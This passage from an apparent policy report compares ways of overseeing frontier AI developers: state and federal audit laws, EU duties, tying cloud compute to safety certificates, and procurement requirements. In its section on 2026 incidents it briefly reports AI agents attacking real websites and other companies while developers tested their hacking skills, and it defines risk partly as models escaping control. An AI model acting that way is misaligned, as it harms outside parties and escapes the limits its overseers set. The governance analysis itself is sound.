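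The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor may not check its own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer in the past 12 months, had a significant role in the subject of the audit. Its report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it had, which should help readers to spot a shallow audit. But the final law bars auditors from taking a job with the developer only while they are working on the audit, whereas an earlier draft would have extended the ban for 12 months afterwards. An auditor can therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the developer days later.

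Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the law's independence rules, and also its reporting rules if their report covers the required subjects. California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

This arrangement addresses part of an objection to AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet and two other trade groups. They argued in a letter that AI auditors should be accountable professionals with recognised credentials, as accountants are. They called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard audit procedures, rules of conduct and the resources for complex audits. Such doubts may help explain why at least four earlier California AI bills lost their audit requirements, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy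 and Consumer Protection read the letter as evidence that the state needed a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

The Chamber also objected to the commission in SB 813, arguing that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and all the other fields that use AI. It said established standards bodies, by contrast, bring together thousands of specialists over many years. TechNet warned that developers would face conflicting requirements in different states, and cited a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Virginia's legislature has also ordered a study of IVOs, due by 1 November 2026, according to PRIA, a policy-tracking service.

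California's legislators offered to add an accountant to the commission but later abolished the commission. Under the final law, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Where feasible, it must also align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept audits a developer has already had done for similar purposes.

These changes address the complaint about seven commissioners but do not supply the missing standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Such standards would probably have to develop through auditing practice, and there will be little of that until someone is required to have an audit.

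### Mandatory audits in Illinois and the federal proposals

Illinois began by requiring audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the act.

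The audit requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a safety framework, its own rules for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

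Once a year, an independent auditor must check whether the developer has met these duties. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have worked with technical experts in frontier model safety. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where such standards have long existed. Nobody has written an equivalent for frontier model safety, so the first auditors will have to settle many questions themselves.

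The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents, but the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. A favourable report is close to a certificate. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

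Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider a trial audit before 2028. A trial could reveal faults early, or it could just teach staff how to answer an auditor's questions. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger penalty is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The audit provisions do not stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad report.

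A federal proposal goes further in several ways. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards agency, would license IVOs, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Frontier developers above the same revenue threshold would have to hire one twice a year.

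Federal IVOs would check compliance and also judge whether a developer's framework, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Judging adequacy requires some standard. The draft defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The definition could give verifiers an external minimum to apply, or it could be so general that each verifier would have to choose its own.

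The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also restrict state rules for three years. Congress could therefore displace the Illinois audits before anyone learns much from them. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a bill containing the part of the draft on audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

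On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

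| | Illinois SB 315 | Draft Great American AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is audited | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The six companies that signed |
| Against what | The law's requirements, including the developer's own framework | The Act's requirements, plus the adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Internal controls |
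| By whom | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer | A federally licensed IVO | An external auditor |
| How often | Every year from 2028 | Twice a year | No schedule fixed by law |
| Consequence of failure | Published report, and fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Possible referral to the Attorney General | None in law |

The accord could still matter, because it applies now, while the Illinois audits are more than a year away and the federal ones may never begin. But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can leave the accord without legal penalty.

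### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. These providers must also test their models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

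The EU AI Act requires an approved body to examine and certify some high-risk products, such as certain medical devices that contain AI, before they can be sold, but it has no such requirement for general-purpose models. Providers of these models can show that they meet their duties under the Act by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a provider of a model with systemic risk writes its own framework and normally brings in external evaluators. It can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find anyone qualified. A favorable evaluation does not give the provider legal clearance.

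The Commission supervises providers itself. It can demand documents, have experts test a model, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the maximum penalties in Illinois. The main weakness is staffing, because the Commission needs enough skilled people to notice when a provider's own account of its risks is wrong.

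### Levels of assurance and the power to block a release

An audit law can specify who does the audit and how often without specifying how thorough it must be. The auditor might spend two weeks reading documents that the developer selected, or months questioning staff and running its own tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of frontier AI, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an audit was.

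Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, with limited access to private information, and roughly matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more of the company's internal information and examine the organisation as well as its models. The higher levels depend less and less on the developer's honesty. At level 4, verification would be continuous and able to withstand deliberate attempts to deceive the auditors. Rival countries might need that kind of assurance before relying on a treaty. AVERI recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced of them.

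The levels measure how much confidence a reader can have in an auditor's conclusions, not how safe the developer is. A level 4 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The Illinois law does not set a level. Its access rules would allow a fairly deep audit, but an auditor that did much less might still satisfy them.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors two months later. Evaluators inside a company can follow changes between tests and read logs from real use. However, both pledges were voluntary, and either company could withdraw its own.

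Even with deeper access or an embedded evaluator, someone must still decide what should happen when the findings are bad. Anthropic's answer has changed. In 2024 the company expected the law to eventually require some third-party testing, but thought the right standards were not yet obvious and that trials should come first. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would have to test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

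A more detailed framework that Anthropic published with the essay would give developers six months from when the rules take effect to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report and have access to its most capable models. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims, especially about the overall level of risk. Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding to reduce evaluators' dependence on the companies they review.

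This is the only American proposal described here under which a failed test could keep a dangerous model off the market. It would also make mistakes much more serious, because a faulty test could delay a useful product by months. An official with the power to block releases could also misuse it. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accidents and agreed engineering limits when they ground an aircraft. General-purpose models still have no such limits, so Anthropic's own doubts from 2024 still apply to the standard, even if the danger has grown since.

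### Passing an audit by changing the framework

Checking a developer against its own framework is useful up to a point. California and New York already require large developers to publish frameworks, but neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow them, according to the law firm Akerman. An Illinois auditor might discover that a developer had promised to test whether each model could help with biological weapons but skipped the test before a rushed release, which the public might never learn without an audit.

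The auditor can do much less if the developer weakens its promise. Suppose a framework prohibits releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills unless its safeguards stop 99 percent of harmful requests in tests. The safeguards on the latest model stop only 90 percent, so ten times as many harmful requests get through as the framework allows. The developer could spend six months improving the safeguards, or it could spend an afternoon revising the framework to require only 90 percent.

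Illinois law permits a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. As written, the law seems to let a developer change a rule, release the model and publish the change a few weeks later. The law lists subjects that every framework must address, but it sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. At the next audit, the developer could truthfully say that it had followed its framework.

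Anthropic dropped a central promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the earliest safety frameworks. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

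Anthropic publicly argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often could not settle whether a model was dangerous enough to trigger stricter rules, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and introduces regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work.

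These are serious reasons, and there is no sign that Anthropic rewrote the policy to pass an audit, since no law required one at the time. But an auditor checking the company against the old version would have had to ask whether it was prepared to stop, while one using the new version would ask about a much narrower promise. Anthropic could have passed both audits and received the same certificate that it "complies with its safety framework." The risk reports do, however, give outsiders more to examine.

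The rewrite is also consistent with Amodei's call four months later for a power to block releases. If competition makes it too damaging for one company to keep a promise to pause, a rule that also binds its competitors removes that excuse.

Developers need to be able to change their frameworks. A test that was hard in 2025 may be trivial a year later, and a rule that made sense for chatbots may be useless for agents. If the law made every framework permanent, developers would write vague ones that committed them to little. Fines for breaking a framework already encourage this. Publishing each change lets critics object, as they did to Anthropic's, but they can't veto it.

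The federal draft would address this more directly by having verifiers judge whether the framework itself is adequate. A developer that changed 99 to 90 would have to persuade an outside verifier that 90 was enough. But the verifier would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable, and two verifiers might disagree. Illinois could make a smaller change without settling that question. It could require the auditor to list every commitment the developer had weakened since the last audit, and delay any weaker rule until the auditor had published an opinion on it.

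## Making access to computing power depend on certification

A developer that gets a bad audit report in Illinois may have to pay a fine, but it can keep training models. It would have far more to lose if it needed a valid safety certificate to get computing power. The US government has attached conditions to computing power several times since 2023, mostly to prevent theft and keep the technology away from foreign rivals.

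### Why computing power makes a good checkpoint

Developers train models by running software over huge amounts of data on specialised chips. Software and data are easy to copy and hide. But the most capable models need data centres with tens of thousands of these chips, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out, and a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. The data centre's operator can lock out a customer, and it already records how long each customer uses the chips to calculate bills. Few companies can supply computing power on this scale, so a government would have few to supervise.

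Many developers rent computing power from cloud providers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose requiring these providers to check who their largest customers are, as banks do. They argue that renting gives a government more control than selling, because nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, whereas a provider can shut off a rented one at any time. They also cite a suggestion by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, that the United States should limit its best chips to buyers who agree to minimum standards.

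### How a cloud provider would check a job

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could refuse computing power to developers that lack a required licence. Providers could treat a safety certificate the same way. If the law required one for any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, roughly the Illinois threshold, a provider could refuse to rent 100,000 chips for a month to an uncertified developer planning such a run.

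The provider would first identify the customer from its registration documents, bank details and the locations of its users. For such a large order, it could also investigate who ultimately owns the company, as banks do with high-risk clients. Otherwise a developer that had lost its certificate could place the order through a new company with a clean record.

Next, the provider would estimate the size of the job. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about 29 days on 100,000 chips.

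The provider knows the chip-hours from its billing records but can only estimate the useful operations, because chips spend some time waiting for data. If the chips' maximum speed were 10¹⁵ operations a second, 69 million chip-hours could produce up to 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A cautious rule would be based on maximum speed and require a certificate for any job above 28 million chip-hours. It would also apply to some runs that reach only 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

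The provider would then look up the certificate in a register kept by the certifier or the regulator. The name must match the customer's, the certificate must be current, and its scope must include training models of this size, so a certificate for the developer's customer-service product would not be enough. The provider should check again during the run. Otherwise, a developer could finish training a model weeks after the certifier suspended its certificate.

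If a developer has no valid certificate, the provider could refuse the order, hold it until the developer produces one, or report it to the regulator. The provider could also slow or stop a job that is already running. A mistaken refusal could delay an honest developer by weeks, so the scheme would need a fast appeals process.

Heim and colleagues' account of what providers could observe in 2024 gives a good idea of what this one would know.

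| Question | What the provider could find out |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | A good deal, though customers can fake some details |
| How much computing power is it using? | 100,000 chips for 694 hours, from billing records that are very hard to falsify |
| Is it training a large model? | Probably, from power use and traffic between computers, though a customer could disguise the job at some cost in speed |
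| What data is the model learning from? | Nothing, without access to confidential files |
| Did the developer run a promised safety test? | Nothing, without access to confidential code or data |

The provider can therefore check that a job needs a certificate and that the customer has one, but not that the developer is doing what the certificate describes. "Confidential computing", a way of running software in a sealed part of a chip, might eventually let a developer prove that it ran a particular test without revealing its model. Heim and colleagues say the technology needs more development.

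A developer could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several providers. If it rented 10,000 chips from each of ten providers, each provider would see only 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to keep records in a common format, so that someone can add them up. Dividing a single run between distant data centres may slow it down, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

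### Building the check into the chips

A government could instead put the check in the hardware, so that it would work even in a data centre the developer owns. In a simple version, the manufacturer builds a lock into each chip that only the regulator's digital signature can open. A certified developer applies for a licence, and the regulator sends a signed file that lists the developer's chips and an expiry date. Each chip verifies the signature and the date before joining a job that uses thousands of chips. After the licence expires, the chip can run only small jobs until it receives a new file.

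The main difficulty is designing a chip that can detect when it is part of a large job. In the example above, each of the 100,000 chips performs 10²¹ operations in 29 days. A chip in a university's cluster of 100, running at the same rate, performs the same number in that time. The lock would therefore have to detect how many chips are working together. Otherwise, every owner, including the university, would need a licence.

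This approach would not affect chips that people already own, unless manufacturers could add the lock through a software update. It would also make the regulator's signing key extremely valuable to thieves, and a fault in the licensing system could halt legitimate work in many data centres at once. Licences lasting several months would reduce the danger from a short failure, but a developer could then keep training for months after losing its certificate.

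### What the US government has tried

Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The rules would not have covered American customers or required certification. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Biden came closer to a safety condition in an order of 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land where companies could build data centres for frontier AI. The leases were to require the companies to follow government security standards for their buildings, equipment and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained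 model behaves). The companies also had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to facilitate evaluations of models that anyone developed or ran at the site.

This would have let the government test models on the site, but the condition set no passing mark, so a company could have met it with a model that did badly. It also applied only on federal land, so a developer that disliked the terms could have built on private land.

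President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offers federal land and financial support for large data centres without requiring any evaluation of models. The administration complained that the old order would have burdened builders with "DEI and climate requirements" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). It may therefore have dropped the evaluation condition for largely unrelated reasons.

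The government tied computing power to certification more directly in its export rules. In October 2024 it began letting foreign data centres prove in advance that they met strict physical and computer security requirements. Suppliers could then ship chips to an approved data centre without a separate licence for each order, according to the trade law firm ST&R.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made this approval much more valuable. It capped the total computing power that most countries, including India, Israel and Poland, could import. A company in one of these countries could get more than six times its country's cap if the Commerce Department certified it, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). But the certification concerned the security of data centres and the company's dealings with hostile countries, so a company could have earned it while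 its customers trained badly tested models.

Supporters in the Biden administration said the rule would keep advanced AI from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partner countries. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, replied that the rule would do nothing for American security and would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The security duties for certified data centres were not due to begin until January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells (2025), so the scheme produced no evidence about whether certification made data centres more secure.

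The Commerce Department formally removed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, along with the route for certified data centres. Its replacement requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed in the worked example, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit is low because the rule is meant to keep computing power from particular countries, and it includes no check on whether a customer develops AI safely.

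A safety scheme could still borrow from the new rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the rule treats the exporter as knowing of a violation. A certification law could likewise treat a missing answer about a certificate as proof that the customer doesn't have one. The rule also applies to chips after they leave the United States, which partly addresses Heim and colleagues' concern that developers would move to countries with weaker oversight.

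WilmerHale doubts that the department has the legal authority for all of this. The department previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. It also supported a bill to extend its powers, but Congress has not passed it. A certificate requirement for American developers using American data centres would be even further from export control, so it would probably need a new law.

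Other measures from 2026 also concern who gets the chips. A January rule on sales to China requires the recipient to screen remote users and an outside laboratory to examine every shipment before export (Federal Register, 2026). The laboratory tests the chips, not the models that customers will train on them. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, a draft US rule would probably require projects buying more than 1,000 chips to get government approval first. The commentary's objection is that applicants would have to reveal sensitive commercial information and get little in return.

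Safety proposals in Congress tend to apply to the developer or to the release of its models. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have IVOs review frontier developers (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Either could work alongside a condition on computing power, since a verifier's report could be the document a cloud provider asks for.

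### Certifying a model that does not exist yet

The provider checks the certificate before the developer trains the model, so nobody can test the model yet. The certifier can examine only procedures, such as the developer's plans for testing and its protection against theft. A developer with excellent procedures could still produce a dangerous model, because the abilities that emerge from training are hard to predict.

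Supporters can reply that procedures matter most at this stage. A developer has to protect a model's weights before anyone steals them, and it needs secure test computers before it has a model that might break out of them. The government could also require further checks during the project. For example, the provider might release half of the 69 million chip-hours at the start and the rest only after an evaluator had tested the unfinished model.

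Checking models in stages is probably the best answer to this problem, but it is expensive. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two days of tests would waste almost $10 million. Tests on an unfinished model may also miss abilities that appear later, including those that developers add after the main training run using much less computing power.

The most useful check would therefore come when the developer has finished the model and wants to offer it to the public. Running a popular model also takes a lot of computing power, and Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could refuse to host unlicensed models. But a provider currently can't tell which model a customer is running without looking at confidential code or data, so it would have to rely on the developer to identify the model correctly.

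### Developers with their own data centres

Some of the largest developers run their own data centres, and others have exclusive partnerships with a cloud provider. A developer that owns its chips would check its own certificate, so no independent party would control access to computing power where the most powerful models are likely to be built.

Heim and colleagues say that the same duties should apply when a company supplies computing power to itself. Egan and Heim allow for this but say it needs more research. The company would then have to keep records of its large jobs and show them to the government. An inspector could compare the records with the data centre's electricity use, and a month of unexplained work by 100,000 chips would be hard to hide. This is a reasonable way to detect violations, but it would not prevent a training run from starting.

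Chip manufacturers could control access to computing power by requiring a certificate before each large sale. However, a developer keeps its chips for years and could let the certificate lapse after delivery. Locks inside the chips would solve that problem, which is the main argument for using them despite their risks.

### Harm from smaller jobs

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is useful only if jobs below it are much less dangerous, and better training methods gradually make that less true. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using about 8.7 million chip-hours, or 36 days on 10,000 chips, and would not need a certificate.

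A person can also do harm without training a large model. They might steal a finished one or download a public one, then retrain it slightly to remove its safeguards. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data could be dangerous at a smaller size, and Biden's 2023 order had special reporting requirements for them. But a cloud provider cannot see what data a customer is using, so it could not have enforced those requirements alone.

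Egan and Heim accept that the threshold would need regular revision, and that oversight of cloud providers would not address every risk from AI. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous projects, but also more of the harmless ones. At the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a developer would need a certificate for a month's work on 10,000 chips. The case for a high threshold is that the newest and largest models are the ones whose abilities nobody has seen before, and that only a few companies can afford to train them. These are good reasons to start with a high threshold, as long as the government doesn't assume that smaller jobs are safe.

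### Providers that profit from the job

At $2 per chip-hour, the training run in the example is worth about $139 million to the cloud provider. A provider that refuses the run loses that money, and perhaps the customer too. This conflict of interest is worse when the provider and the developer are partners. In 2024, OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had ties to Amazon and Google.

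A provider might also be too strict. Some cloud companies build their own models, and one of them could use a small error in a rival's paperwork as an excuse to delay the rival's training run. It could also learn from the rival's records how large a model the rival was planning.

The best response to both dangers is to leave the provider very little to decide. The certifier would judge the developer, and the provider would only have to check the register and refuse any developer without a valid certificate. Penalties would still be necessary. If inspectors caught one illegal job in four, the fine would have to be more than four times the profit from a job to make cheating unprofitable on average. Governments already make banks turn away profitable customers under rules against money laundering, so the provider's conflict of interest justifies inspections but doesn't justify rejecting the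 idea.

### Which incidents of 2026 it could have prevented

Requiring certification for large training runs would probably not have stopped agents from attacking real websites while developers were testing their hacking skills. The danger came from how developers used models they already had. A test that runs on 1,000 chips for three days performs about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold. If the developer had rented the chips, the provider would have seen an established customer using machines it had paid for.

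Certification could have helped if it had covered internal testing and the auditors had checked that the test computers had no route to outside systems. The threat of losing computing power might then have persuaded managers to isolate those computers properly before the tests began. After a first attack, a regulator could have suspended the developer's access to large clusters until the developer fixed the problem, but the agents could have carried out further attacks from a much smaller cluster.

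Customer checks have a better chance of catching the diversion of chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, a supplier that investigated who was using the chips might have discovered the arrangement. That would have helped enforce export controls, but it would not have changed how carefully anyone tested a model.

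## Making purchases depend on certification

A customer that asks for a certificate gives up much less than a cloud provider that turns away an uncertified developer, because the provider loses income while the customer has to choose between suppliers anyway. Customers also rarely need a new law to ask for one. California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which ordered a review of how the state buys AI, ranks public purchasing among the most powerful tools governments have for shaping a market. How well purchasing improves safety depends on what the buyer asks for, what it accepts as proof, and how much the seller would lose by refusing the terms.

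### From tender to termination

A state agency that wants an AI agent to answer questions about unemployment benefits might ask for a safety certificate in its tender, the document that invites companies to bid. The certificate would have to be current, come from an accredited certifier, and cover the agent on offer. The agency could also ask for the audit reports behind the certificates. It would then either reject every bidder without a certificate or give certified bidders extra points.

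The contract requires the winning bidder to keep the certificate valid, tell the agency if the certifier suspends it, and give notice before changing the model. The agency checks the register from time to time and perhaps runs its own tests. If the certificate lapses or the agent fails a test, the agency would normally give the seller written notice and some time to fix the problem before ending the contract.

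A carelessly drafted tender can make the later steps pointless. If it asks only for "a recognised AI safety certificate", a bidder can submit one for a different product, and the agency will struggle to end the contract later on the grounds that it wanted something better.

Large companies go through similar steps in private, sending suppliers a questionnaire and asking for a SOC 2 report or, more recently, an AIUC-1 certificate. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), AIUC's chief executive likened AIUC-1 to SOC 2 as a way for startups to win buyers' trust. A company can drop a supplier on a hunch, but a public agency generally has to publish its criteria and treat bidders alike, which is fairer but makes it harder to act on a suspicion that a certificate is worthless.

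Desai advises executives to find out who did an assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. She warns that customers may take a favourable but narrow report as an endorsement of the whole system.

### What US federal agencies must ask for

The main federal rule on buying AI is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget that applies to tenders issued since about the end of September 2025. It doesn't require an outside safety certificate and relies mainly on agencies to do their own checking.

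Before writing the tender, agency staff list the risks and judge whether the use is likely to be "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output would be the main basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, civil rights, access to housing, human life or critical infrastructure. The agency must then test the systems on offer as far as practicable. The contract must let the agency keep monitoring the winning system, for example every quarter or twice a year.

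When the agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use its own test data. The vendor should not be able to see this data, and it should resemble real use as closely as possible. If the agency lets the vendor do the testing instead, it must monitor the testing closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to check. The memo also encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. Under a companion memo, agencies must stop or pause any high-impact AI that doesn't meet minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review.

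The agency's own testing can serve its purposes better than a certificate, because it tests the version it will use, under its own conditions, and can test it again after an update. But the tests protect the agency and the people it serves. They might show that the benefits agent misquotes the rules on sick pay, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its developer can keep a more powerful model under control. The memo also exempts intelligence agencies, AI that forms part of national security systems, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally in its work.

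A separate presidential order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Those criteria also have little to do with severe risk.

FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services, comes closer to compulsory certification. In its traditional form, an independent assessor, usually paid by the cloud company, tests the service against a long list of security controls, such as encryption, access rights and logging. The number of controls depends on how much damage would result if someone stole, altered or blocked access to the government's data. A government agency reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service. The company must then keep reporting weaknesses and be reassessed every year.

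FedRAMP therefore addresses one kind of risk that matters for AI, because its controls may make a model's weights harder to steal if the developer stores them inside the approved service. But a secure cloud service can still run a model that gives dangerous advice.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the federal government, has also been drafting a clause on AI. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the revised draft of June 2026 would apply wherever a language model processes government data, and its duties would pass down the whole supply chain to model developers that have no contract with the government. The clause is about protecting data, but a safety clause could pass duties down in the same way, reaching a frontier developer through the small company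 that sells its model to an agency.

Industry pressure has already softened the draft. The GSA added an exception for trade secrets and a requirement to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. Letson and colleagues call the clause a proposed rule, while BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* describes it as a request for comments that comes before formal rulemaking. Either way, the June text was not yet binding.

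### California's two orders

California began with disclosure. Since early 2025, the state's tenders have had to include language about disclosing generative AI, and its model contracts contain terms on the subject, according to a policy notice from the California Department of General Services (2025). The notice also abolished a separate form that agencies had used to report generative AI.

Governor Newsom's order of 30 March 2026 went further, giving two departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new "certifications" for companies that want to sell to the state. Vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. These attestations are not certificates in the sense used here, because no outside body has to check them. The order names no severe risks, but its list is open-ended and it mentions public safety,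 so the departments could have included them.

The order doesn't have the force of law and doesn't direct agencies to review existing contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). Any binding requirement would have to come from the departments that act on the order.

Newsom did not use purchasing when he turned to severe risks six months later. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, cites AI agents that hacked other companies and apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons. It moves the deadline for the state's IVO criteria forward by eight months, to 1 May 2027, and asks for proposals to strengthen the law. The proposals that followed in November call for safety standards set by the state, compulsory independent verification and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Governor of California's *Governor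 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would still have to enact them.

| Rule or proposal | What the seller has to show | Who checks | Severe AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI purchasing memo | That the system works for the agency's purpose | Mostly the agency | Only where the agency's own use could cause it |
| FedRAMP | Security controls on a cloud service | Independent assessor and an agency | Indirectly, if the controls protect model weights |
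| GSA draft clause, June 2026 | Safeguards for government data | The contracting parties | No |
| California order, March 2026 | Policies on illegal content, bias and civil rights | No outside checker required | Not named |
| California proposals, November 2026 | Compliance with state safety standards | Independent verifiers | Yes, but through legislation, not purchasing |

### Buying the certificate without the work

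In a hypothetical example, a company can earn $3 million from a contract, before the cost of meeting the buyer's safety requirement. A certificate costs $0.2 million. The safety work it is supposed to represent, such as rebuilding the agent so that a hijacked conversation cannot reach customer records, costs $5 million. The company can get the certificate without doing that work because the auditors mainly look at documents.

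| Seller's choice | Buyer accepts any certificate | Buyer's retest always exposes missing work |
|---|---|---|
| Don't bid | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the certificate only | $2.8 million gain | $0.2 million loss |
| Buy the certificate and do the work | $2.2 million loss | $2.2 million loss |

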